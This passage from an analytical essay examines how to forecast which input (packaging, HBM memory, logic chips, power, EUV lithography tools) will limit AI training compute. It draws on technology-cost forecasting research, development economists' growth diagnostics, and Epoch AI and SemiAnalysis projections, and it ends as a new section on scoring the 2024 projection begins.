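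log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise.

The forecast is the latest cost extended at the average past rate. Noise accumulates from year to year, and any mistake in the estimated rate repeats every year, so the variance of the error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of the yearly noise and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the rate. With noise of 15 percent and twenty years of data, a ten-year forecast has a typical error of a factor of 1.8. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which widens the errors.

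"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tested forecasts that extended each technology's past cost trend, and found that the method described the actual forecast errors well across technologies and time horizons. Costs changed at very different rates from one technology to another, but each technology's rate tended to persist. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the inflation-adjusted price of coal showed no trend over 150 years. Some trends did break, and the error estimates include those breaks, but they were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. People with detailed knowledge of a technology did not necessarily forecast better. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

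Bottlenecks were presumably as common in these industries as in AI. The trends may have stayed steady because the past rate of improvement already included the delays that bottlenecks caused. A technology's cost depends on many components, and in any year some are stuck while others improve. The average pace will therefore hold if new obstacles are about as hard as the old ones. This may also explain why overall progress can continue when one component stalls. Transistor counts, for example, kept rising after clock speeds stalled because engineers had other ways to use smaller transistors.

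The main rival method is the experience curve, or Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared it with Moore's law in 2013. According to their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. The algebra implies this, because if cumulative production x grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as x^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is a steady trend over time. The two forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If a power shortage stops factories from expanding, for example, Wright's law predicts slower progress, but the Moore's law forecast stays the same.

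These tests give little support to a forecast like the extended *AI and Compute* trend. The formula gives a wide error range for projecting five years of data over nine years. But for a million-fold miss to fall within two standard errors, compute would have had to jump above or drop below its trend by a factor of about four in a typical year. The miss is much more likely to reflect a change in the trend than chance.

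The more basic difference is that Farmer and Lafond tested costs, while OpenAI measured a quantity that grew mostly because people spent more. A product's cost can fall for decades without anyone approving a larger budget. Spending on one training run can multiply quickly while it is small, but not once it takes up a large part of a company's budget. Carey's figures can be used to roughly separate the effects of cheaper computation and higher spending. At constant spending, cheaper computation would have raised the record from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to between 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 by 2026. The actual figure of 10^26 to 10^27 is higher because budgets grew, though not nearly fast enough to reach 6 × 10^32. A forecaster in 2018 could have estimated the effect of cheaper computation from past prices, but estimating the growth in budgets required a judgement about how much companies would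 be willing to pay.

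## Prices, shortages and workarounds as evidence of scarcity

A car manufacturer can calculate its shadow prices because it knows its production plan and the capacity of every department. Nobody has that information for a national economy or for the AI industry, so analysts have to infer which input is the binding constraint from what people pay for each input, how long they wait for it and how much trouble they take to do without it. Development economists have the most practice at this, and their tests apply fairly well to computer hardware.

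### Growth diagnostics

Hausmann and colleagues wrote *Growth Diagnostics* for governments that could not carry out every desirable reform at once. They begin with a standard model in which capital grows at the rate

s × [r(1 − τ) − ρ],

where r is the return on investment, τ is the share of that return investors expect to lose to taxes, corruption or expropriation, ρ is the cost of finance, and s measures how willing households are to postpone consumption. Growth can therefore be slow because investments earn little, because investors cannot keep what they earn, or because finance is too expensive. Each of these has its own possible causes. Low returns may come from bad roads or a lack of skilled workers, for example, and expensive finance from weak local banks or wary foreign lenders. An analyst works down this tree of causes and discards the branches that don't fit the evidence.

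Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador around the year 2000 shows why prices are useful evidence of scarcity. Both countries had grown slowly despite major reforms, saved little and had some of the least-schooled workforces in Latin America. They also had similar amounts of credit to private businesses. An analyst who looked only at these quantities would have prescribed more saving and more schooling for both. But in 1998 Brazil's real overnight interest rate was over 30 percent, and foreign lenders demanded about 12 percentage points more than they did on safe bonds. El Salvador had an investment-grade credit rating and the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had so much spare money that they lent it to companies in neighbouring countries. Brazil was short of savings, while El Salvador was short of projects worth investing in. Wages showed that schooling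 was also scarcer in Brazil, where an extra year of school raised them by about as much as anywhere in the region. In El Salvador the increase was below the regional average.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned this reasoning into four general tests. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US foreign-aid agency, uses them to choose what to fund, and MCC's *Constraints Analysis* puts them as questions, roughly as follows:

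1. Is the price of the input high?
2. When its supply changes, does investment or growth change too?
3. Do people accept large costs or risks to get around the shortage?
4. Do businesses that depend heavily on the input struggle while those that need little of it thrive?

MCC explains the last test with animals. If camels thrive in a place and hippos are missing, water is probably scarce there.

Several tests together can be conclusive, even though no single one is. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, describes the reasoning as Bayesian: the analyst starts with a probability that an input binds and revises it after each piece of evidence. If five inputs are equally likely to be the one that binds, each starts at 20 percent. A symptom that appears in 80 percent of cases where an input binds, and in 20 percent of cases where it does not, raises that input's probability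 to 50 percent. A second, equally informative symptom raises it to 80 percent. This assumes that the two symptoms are independent, which they often aren't. For instance, people usually look for a workaround because the price is high.

### Objections from development economists

Some of the strongest complaints came from people who had to use the method. IDB's *Rethinking the growth diagnostics framework* (2016), a blog post about the method's use at development banks, argues that the method seldom produces priorities because an analyst can present almost any problem as a major constraint. *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach* (Felipe and Usui, 2008) similarly warns that indiscriminate use leads to wrong conclusions.

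MCC's results allow a rough check of the first complaint. Its summary table covers 30 country programmes and lists 100 binding constraints, a little over three per programme. Access to finance appears only twice, although credit is scarce in most poor countries, so the tests did rule out a commonly suspected constraint. But governance appears 20 times, and MCC's category includes regulation, the rule of law and political stability, which is too broad to help a government decide what to do next.

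Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, concedes that the evidence will rarely be conclusive and claims only that it can shorten a long list of possible constraints. He describes an exercise on South Africa that he runs with senior World Bank economists. Every year they quickly dismiss the usual explanations, such as poor governance and bad infrastructure, and settle on a few problems, typically high labour costs and uncompetitive exports. The method can therefore produce agreement, but the agreed answer may still be wrong.

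Aghion and Durlauf (2009) raise a more technical objection in *From Growth Theory to Policy Design*. According to Lippolis, they point out that the method cannot handle an input for which both supply and demand are lacking. If a country has few engineers and few companies that could employ them, engineers' wages will not be unusually high, so the price test will not identify education as a constraint. Training engineers or attracting companies would achieve little alone, but doing both might transform the economy. The test misses this possibility because prices reflect the value of small changes from the present situation, and doing both would be a large change.

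Felipe and Usui also question the assumption that faster growth requires more investment, since countries can grow for a while by using existing capital better. Another critic, Francisco Rodríguez, asked why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. Hausmann and his co-authors, who developed the method, seem to accept his point in practice, because their country reports often recommend working on several constraints. Dixit (2007), in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, wanted a Bayesian procedure in which, by Lippolis's account, researchers would compile a table of causes, their prior probabilities and their effects. Hausmann and his co-authors agreed that this was better in theory, but kept the tree because it is easier to follow.

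For forecasters, the most serious limitation of the tests is that they identify only the current constraint. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, despite weak institutions, and then had a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues explain that the shadow price of better institutions rose as the economy grew. An analyst who applied the four tests in 1995 would probably have found that institutions were not the binding constraint, and would have been correct for several years. Rodrik recommends repeating the diagnosis as conditions change, and describes China as having dealt in turn with agriculture, industry, foreign trade and finance. Repeating the diagnosis works when remedies act quickly, but is less help to a company that must order power equipment five years before it needs it.

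### Technical imbalances and reverse salients

Historians of technology arrived at something like the third test independently. In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why inventors work on some problems and ignore others, given that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve. Prices do not fully explain the choice, since a company gains from cutting any of its costs. He answered that improving one part of a process often exposes the limits of another, and that this technical imbalance focuses people's attention. In eighteenth-century England, the flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn, and a series of spinning machines followed. Once yarn became plentiful, inventors turned to weaving.

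Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, called the lagging part of a system a "reverse salient", after the military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind the rest. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he applied the idea to Thomas Edison's direct-current system, which lit its first district of New York in 1882 and whose lagging part was distribution. The system delivered electricity at the low voltage Edison's lamps needed. Physics World explains that losses along the cables meant power stations had to be within a kilometre or so of their customers. Because these losses depend on the square of the current, sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy in the same cable. But engineers of the time had no practical way to raise and lower the voltage of direct current.

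Edison's engineers introduced a three-wire layout that needed much less copper, and they tried different arrangements of generators and storage batteries. These efforts are good evidence that distribution was the binding constraint, but none of them removed it. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold a rival system based on alternating current, which used transformers to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it for customers. The solution came from replacing Edison's system, so a forecast based on improvements to his cables would have missed it.

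Inventors' effort is an imperfect guide to which constraints matter, because inventors choose problems they think they can solve and may do little work on an important one that looks hopeless. Reverse salients are also much easier to identify afterwards, when the successful inventions are known. A lagging component matters only if people want more from the system. Edison's cables were adequate for a dense city district but became a serious obstacle when customers farther away wanted electricity.

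### Packaging, memory and logic chips

AI hardware is an unusually clear example of one constraint replacing another. An AI chip needs three main components. Logic dies do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and feeds it to them, and advanced packaging joins the two with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each went to the four leading US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

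| Component | Share used by the four designers | Period as the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | nearly all of TSMC's output at the peak, later 80–85% | late 2024 to early 2025 |
| HBM | nearly all of world supply in the second half of 2025 | 2025, expected to last through 2027 |
| Leading-edge logic | about 11% of world capacity in 2024 and 2025 | expected to tighten later |

The first limit was packaging, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC performs. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and the designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. This fits the second test, since output grew when the constraint loosened. HBM then ran short, and all three large suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, were effectively sold out.

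A high share, like those in the table, is not in itself a sign of scarcity. AI chips are almost the only use for this kind of packaging and for HBM, so their designers would take most of the supply even in a glut. The designers' share of HBM also jumped in early 2025 partly because the United States had just restricted exports to China, which had been a major buyer. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024. The restrictions freed memory for American buyers, which on its own should have eased the shortage, but the shortage grew because new chips used much more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the H200.

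The rising cost of HBM is similarly ambiguous. Memory grew from about half of component costs at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025, and accounted for around $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in spending, but some of this growth reflects larger quantities. The third test provides better evidence. Major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV tools in them, which buyers do not normally do when they can get what they need by placing an order.

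Logic was a softer constraint, in Epoch AI's terms. Factories for advanced logic were busy too, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so a designer of AI chips could get more by outbidding a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory. An input can be fully used worldwide and still not limit the industry willing to pay the most for it. Outbidding other buyers will help less as the AI chip industry grows. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and if AI chips take up half of a process's capacity, there will be far fewer phone makers left to outbid. How soon this happens depends largely on how many EUV tools ASML can deliver.

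The fourth test is harder to apply, but a few companies seem well suited to a memory shortage. Groq, an American chip company, designed processors that keep their data in memory on the logic die and use no HBM. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. A shortage of HBM makes such designs more attractive, but Nvidia may have paid mainly for how quickly Groq's chips answer users' requests. Makers of cheap phones are more vulnerable to a shortage, because memory is a large part of what their products cost and they have little room to raise prices when it becomes expensive.

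### Chip rents, memory prices and on-site power

The rent for an old chip is useful evidence of scarcity because the chip itself does not change. Better chips arrive every year, so the rent should fall. Renting an Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, typically cost $4 an hour or more in 2023 and around $2 by 2025. But between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 the rent rose by roughly a third, even though manufacturers were shipping faster chips in record numbers. Demand for computing must have been growing faster than supply.

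The rent does not show which input was short, because a rented chip comes with a building, cooling and electricity, and a shortage of any of these would raise the rent. Comparing the rent with the resale price of a chip on its own would help. If chips are scarce, both prices should be high, but if powered buildings are scarce, running chips should be expensive while unconnected ones are cheap or sit in storage. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the second situation in autumn 2025, when he said that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. HBM was sold out at the same time. Both shortages can exist at once, because one company may have chips on order and be waiting for buildings while another has buildings and cannot get chips.

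Memory prices also rose sharply. According to Reuters, Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte module of ordinary memory rose from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. These modules share limited factory space with HBM, although AI chips do not use them in place of HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so ordinary memory becomes scarce when manufacturers switch production to HBM. Buyers of HBM usually agree prices well in advance, so an HBM shortage can show up sooner in the price of ordinary memory.

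The clearest signs that electricity is scarce are workarounds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI forecaster Romeo Dean report in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that connecting a large new source of electricity to the US grid takes more than five years. Some of the largest data centres, including Meta's Orion and xAI's Colossus, therefore generate power on site. A company that does this has to buy and run its own power station, which it would be unlikely to do if it could get a grid connection on reasonable terms.

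On-site generation is evidence that grid connections are scarce, rather than fuel or electricity in general. Most transmission lines have spare capacity except at times of peak demand. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres reduced their use 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year. The shadow price of grid capacity is therefore close to zero for most of the year and very high for a few hours, which an average electricity price does not reflect.

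A workaround also limits how tightly a constraint can bind. If any company could generate its own power without delay for an extra $1 billion per gigawatt, none would pay more than that for a faster grid connection. The shortage would then raise costs without stopping construction. But this workaround has its own bottleneck, since a large gas turbine reserved in mid-2026 would arrive in 2031. Companies have turned to smaller turbines, engines and other sources, so the limit on power depends on how quickly the combined supply from all of these can grow.

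### Whether a small cost share rules out power

Some analysts think power is unlikely to hold AI back because it is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Patel and Dean put power generation at about 7 percent of the cost, compared with 60 to 70 percent for chips. A company that paid twice as much for generation to get electricity sooner would therefore raise its total cost by only about 7 percent. Epoch AI argued similarly in December 2025 that companies already paying so much for chips can afford a large premium for power.

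Delay is expensive because chips lose value quickly. Patel and Dean assume that chips are worthless after three years. If chips make up 65 percent of the total cost, each month they sit idle wastes about 1.8 percent of that total, so doubling the cost of generation pays for itself if power arrives four months earlier. The rise in H100 rental prices in 2026 suggests that three years is too short when computing is scarce. If chips last six years, the company would need power about eight months earlier to break even, which is still much less than the five-year wait for the grid.

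The 7 percent figure seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's 2024 report on scaling through 2030, which estimated that power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. Part of the difference is that the 7 percent is a share of the cost of the whole data centre, which is equivalent to 10 to 12 percent of the cost of the chips. The rest must come from the cost of power per watt, the cost of chips per watt, or both. Patel and Dean expect $2 trillion to buy about 66 gigawatts of data centres in 2030, or $30 a watt. Seven percent of that is about $2 a watt, roughly the cost of a gas plant. In 2024 a leading chip cost about $30,000 and needed around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. That is a little over $20 a watt, so 40 percent would be between $8 and $9.

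Patel and Dean's chips, at 60 to 70 percent of $30, cost $18 to $21 a watt, which is about the same, so the rest of the difference comes from a roughly fourfold gap in the cost of power. A figure of $8 or $9 is too high for a gas plant alone, but would fit a broader definition that includes transmission and electrical equipment, or a more expensive source. Patel and Dean estimate that a data centre running only on solar power needs panels with 4 to 7 times its own capacity, as well as batteries. Both percentages can therefore be reasonable, but they describe different things, and an argument based on cheap generation should not use the lower figure for a site that needs new power lines or solar panels.

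Both figures are consistent with power being the binding constraint. A small cost share means that buyers can tolerate a much higher price, but whether that price brings more electricity depends on suppliers. Suppose each gigawatt of data centre earns $40 billion over its life, generation costs $2 billion and everything else costs $28 billion. Power is then 7 percent of the cost. If only ten gigawatts are available, companies would be willing to pay up to $12 billion for the generation to supply an eleventh, six times what it costs to build. Their bids would determine who gets the ten gigawatts and enrich the owners of power stations, but would add an eleventh only if someone could build it.

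The argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Cost shares measure an input's importance only when companies can buy it freely, and the dispute is about whether they can. In the example, power has a cost share of 7 percent but is the only input that can raise output.

Packaging is a counterexample, because a shortage of it held back the whole industry in late 2024 and early 2025 even though it made up a small share of what buyers paid for finished chips. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, at least half of it on memory, while Nvidia alone had revenue of about $200 billion. Packaging was therefore at most about an eighth of what buyers paid, and probably far less. The constraint eased within about a year, so the small cost share was a fair guide to how long the shortage would last, though not to whether it would occur.

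Power equipment may take longer. Patel and Dean estimate that the three largest turbine manufacturers expect to sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, and that they invest around $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If data-centre companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. But manufacturers have reasons to hesitate. They expanded massively in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to surge, and nearly went bankrupt when it did not. A factory has to earn back its cost over decades, so a few years of high prices are not enough unless buyers also take on the risk that demand collapses. Buyers are trying to take on that risk for memory by offering to finance SK Hynix's production lines.

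Patel and Dean advise against underrating how much supply can respond to price. Over five or ten years this seems right for power generation, which has many possible sources and no physical limit near current needs. Over one or two years, companies can use only the equipment that already exists or is on order, plus whatever power they can free by being flexible or by outbidding others. A cost share of 7 percent is compatible with a severe shortage during that time. Even companies with generous budgets have to find the electricians and builders to install everything.

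### When prices mislead

Market prices can stay low while an input is the binding constraint, partly because of long contracts. A buyer that agreed on a price for memory a year ago keeps paying it after a shortage begins, so the average price paid lags behind current conditions. Prices in new contracts and spot sales respond sooner, but these deals may cover only a small part of the market. Spot prices can therefore exaggerate how much most buyers are paying, even when they give a good idea of what one more unit is worth.

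Some suppliers also ration what they sell. ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV tools, and no one can make the most advanced chips in volume without them. It could presumably charge much more in a shortage, but it has a handful of large customers it expects to serve for decades, and it tends to price tools by what they can do and let customers wait for delivery. TSMC behaves similarly. Patel and Dean calculate that Nvidia turned about $6 billion worth of TSMC's yearly investment into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Part of that gap is what customers pay for Nvidia's designs and software, but TSMC clearly could have charged more. When suppliers ration, waiting times and offers of finance are better evidence of scarcity than list prices.

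Queues can overstate scarcity, as when they include duplicate requests for grid connections. Buyers of memory and turbines also have an incentive to order early and order too much if a place in the queue costs little. Speculation affects prices too, especially those of storable goods. Manufacturers that expect memory to be scarce next year will stock up now, which raises today's price even if current production is enough for current use. That price is some evidence of future scarcity, but the evidence is only as reliable as the buyers' expectations, and the price can fall quickly once they start using up their stocks.

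The best-known attempt to settle an argument about scarcity with prices is a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer. He and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, notionally bought $200 worth of each, and bet that the same quantities would together cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

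Simon had argued that high prices encourage people to find new deposits, use less and switch to other materials. This is a sound explanation of why shortages often end, but the bet was weak evidence for it. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and the price of tin fell partly because a cartel that had propped it up collapsed in 1985. Economists who later reran the bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 found that Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the time. Conclusions drawn from chip rents depend just as much on the dates chosen. Judged by rents, computing was becoming plentiful from 2023 to 2025 and scarce from autumn 2025 to spring 2026.

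## Projections of power and chip supply

Prices and queues show what is scarce today, so forecasters use engineering projections to estimate what will be scarce in a later year, such as 2030. They estimate how much of each input will exist by then, convert each amount into the same unit of output, and take the lowest. This is the min(chips, power, workers) calculation from the data-centre example, with estimates in place of known quantities. The estimates are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which has an easily overlooked effect on the answer.

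### Four ceilings on training compute

Epoch AI made such a projection in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays within a training run) would each allow. It gave each estimate as an 80 percent interval, with a 10 percent chance that the true figure is below the range and a 10 percent chance that it is above.

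The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama needed, or 6 gigawatts.

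Estimating supply took more guesswork. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024, and growth of 15 percent a year would bring that to 90 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI subtracted 60 gigawatts for ordinary internet and cloud services, which left 30 for AI. It assumed that the best-supplied company would have a third of this and could devote 80 percent of its share to a single training run. That comes to about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the trend requires.

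The 30-gigawatt figure is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If total capacity grew by 20 percent a year, AI would get about 60 gigawatts, and at 10 percent it would get 11. This sensitivity helps explain the wide final range of 2 to 45 gigawatts, or 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The growth rates also come largely from forecasts of how much power data centres would use, which may be well below what suppliers could provide at a higher price. Epoch AI called its figure arguably conservative for this reason. It thought a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power with three to five years' notice.

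An 8-gigawatt training run would probably need several sites, since Epoch AI expected the largest single campus to reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Each data centre would process part of a batch of training data, and the sites would combine their results before starting the next batch. Epoch AI estimated that the links carrying those results between sites would allow runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a looser limit than power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* later worked through a 10-gigawatt run split across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It concluded that developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites before splitting runs this way.

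Epoch AI based its estimate of the chip ceiling on factory output. It assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with planned expansions of packaging and HBM, and that each new chip would be faster than the last. It also assumed that companies would divide the chips among themselves and keep some to serve users. Its central estimate for one training run was chips with the combined computing power of 100 million H100s, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The range was 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. If TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips, the ceiling would be several times higher.

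Latency would limit training even if chips and power were unlimited. Training software processes data in batches and must finish updating the model on one batch before it starts the next. Each update works through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Each layer requires eight matrix multiplications in sequence, each taking at least 14 microseconds within a single server, partly because the chips have to exchange results. That adds up to 110 microseconds per layer, or around 400 in a very large cluster. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but past a certain size they bring little benefit. Since bigger models have more layers and need more data, at some point the updates no longer fit into nine months of training. Epoch AI put that point between 3 × 10^30 and 1 × 10^32 FLOP.

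The ceiling for data, discussed in the next section, was 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. It did not try to determine whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### The lowest of several uncertain ceilings

The midpoint of the power range is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so there is about a 50% chance that enough power will be available for the run. But the run needs all four inputs. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that the four ceilings are independent and that each is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Epoch AI's own model used other distributions and linked some of the inputs.

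| Input | 80% range (FLOP) | Midpoint | Chance it permits 2 × 10^29 | Chance it is the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 | 50% | 59% |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^29 | 80% | 23% |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3.5 × 10^30 | 82% | 17% |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^31 | over 99% | under 1% |

The chance that all four permit the run is

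0.500 × 0.796 × 0.816 × 0.999 ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. The median of the lowest ceiling is about 1 × 10^29 FLOP, half the median for power. This happens because even when power turns out to be plentiful, one of the other inputs may not be. A forecaster who looks only at the midpoints will be too optimistic about the largest possible run, even if each midpoint is a fair estimate.

The midpoint estimate for the data ceiling is 17 times as high as the one for power, but data still has about a one-in-six chance of being the lowest ceiling because its range spans a factor of more than 3,000. If researchers established that the data ceiling was at its midpoint, the chance of a 2 × 10^29 run would rise from 32 to 40 percent.

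Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since a boom in AI spending would pay for both power stations and chip factories. Epoch AI set a correlation of 0.5 between their growth rates. If all four ceilings rose and fell together, the chance of the run would be the same as for power alone, 50 percent. For these ranges, the chance is therefore likely to be between a third and a half. Taking the minimum is also a little too strict because the inputs can partly replace one another. A company short of power can train on fewer chips for longer.

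The correction is smaller when measured in time. If training compute quadruples every year, halving the ceiling means the trend reaches it only six months sooner.

### Lithography tools as a limit on chips

Epoch AI's chip ceiling depends mainly on packaging and memory, which manufacturers can expand within a few years. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the lasting limit is further up the supply chain, in ASML's EUV tools. He makes this argument in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

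His calculation starts with the silicon wafers for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. These take about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers need far fewer passes each, around five on average, and bring the total to about 2 million. A tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so one gigawatt a year requires

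2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4 tools,

which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to roughly 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

Two assumptions raise this figure. It assumes that every EUV tool in the world is used for AI, which, as Patel points out, leaves none for phones or PCs. It also assumes that tools delivered during 2030 work all year, although ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer and spend months reassembling and testing it. Other assumptions lower the figure. Patel holds each tool's speed constant for simplicity, but ASML keeps improving it. A new memory design that stacks cells vertically could also greatly reduce the number of EUV passes per bit, although manufacturers don't expect it until around the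 end of the decade.

The limit matters only if demand reaches it. Patel puts AI chip production in 2026 at 20 to 30 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the chips' energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the electricity they draw grows about 1.8-fold a year. The table projects that growth from 25 gigawatts, the midpoint of Patel's range, and compares it with his tool counts, using interpolated values for the years between his figures.

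| Year | Chips at current growth (GW a year) | Limit if AI gets all EUV tools | Limit if AI gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 99 | 49 |
| 2027 | 45 | 121 | 61 |
| 2028 | 80 | 146 | 73 |
| 2029 | 142 | 173 | 86 |
| 2030 | 254 | 201 | 101 |

The crossover comes in 2028 if AI gets half the tools and in 2030 if it gets all of them. This fits Patel's own date of 2028 or 2029, although his assumption about how many wafers a gigawatt requires becomes less reliable with each new chip generation.

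ASML's output is limited by how quickly its suppliers can expand. Each tool contains about 18 precise mirrors or lenses, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, which Patel guesses has fewer than a thousand people working on them. The light source comes from San Diego and other parts from Connecticut and Europe, and the supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies. Patel acknowledges that supply is limited partly because these companies haven't tried to expand quickly, since they don't believe demand will be so high. The limit of 100 tools a year is therefore partly a forecast of what suppliers will believe. If they received firm orders today, they could presumably produce somewhat more by 2030, though it's hard to say how much.

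Chipmakers could also return to older factories that don't need EUV. Patel thinks this is unlikely on a large scale because the resulting chips would lose more performance than one would expect from counting operations alone. Large models run on many chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Splitting a model over more, weaker chips therefore slows it down. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 20 times faster than the previous Hopper generation for some uses. But he also says both use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the gain must come from design and networking. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to older factories, which makes this option look better than he suggests.

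Companies short of chips can also run each one at higher power. AI chips use about one watt per square millimetre, and Patel estimates that doubling this might yield 20 percent more performance. This is worthwhile when chips are scarcer than power.

Patel's firm sells data on chip factories, data centres and power equipment, so he benefits when people think the supply chain is hard to understand. Outsiders can't check some of his figures. When asked for one company's capacity, he answered, "Buy my data." But the EUV calculation uses so few numbers that anyone can redo it with different ones.

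### Lead times and alternatives

Patel expects chips to replace power as the constraint mainly because chip factories take longer to build than data centres. The lead times below combine his figures with Epoch AI's for grid connections and the manufacturer's turbine delivery date quoted earlier.

| Input | Lead time | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | under a year at best; Amazon has managed eight months | prefabricated modules, older sites |
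| Large gas turbine | delivery in 2031 if reserved in mid-2026 | smaller turbines, engines, fuel cells, solar panels with batteries |
| US grid connection | about five years on average; about ten for a new transmission line | on-site generation |
| Chip factory | two to three years | buying or converting an existing factory |
| EUV tool | limited by ASML's output of 70 to 100 a year | older lithography, with worse chips |

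An input with a long wait can limit AI less than one with a shorter wait if it has a substitute. A new transmission line takes three or four times as long to build as a chip factory, but a data centre can run without one. EUV tools have no good alternative, and ASML's rate of production matters more than the wait for any particular order. Turbines would limit AI as severely as EUV tools if nothing else could generate electricity.

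An industry can fall behind demand without any technical obstacle. Memory makers, for example, lost money in 2023 and stopped building new plants. They resumed only after prices had risen, and Patel expects no substantial new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. He thinks chipmakers will be short of clean rooms for their tools until then, and that EUV tools will become the limit later.

AI can still take more capacity from phones and PCs, although he says it can't. Later in the interview he says that consumer devices still account for more than half of memory demand, and that phone sales could fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. That would free a lot of memory for AI, but it would make things much harder for people who want cheap phones.

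### The 2024 projection against later data

Epoch AI's projection was for 2030, so it is too early to score it fully, but some of the intermediate steps can be compared with what happened.

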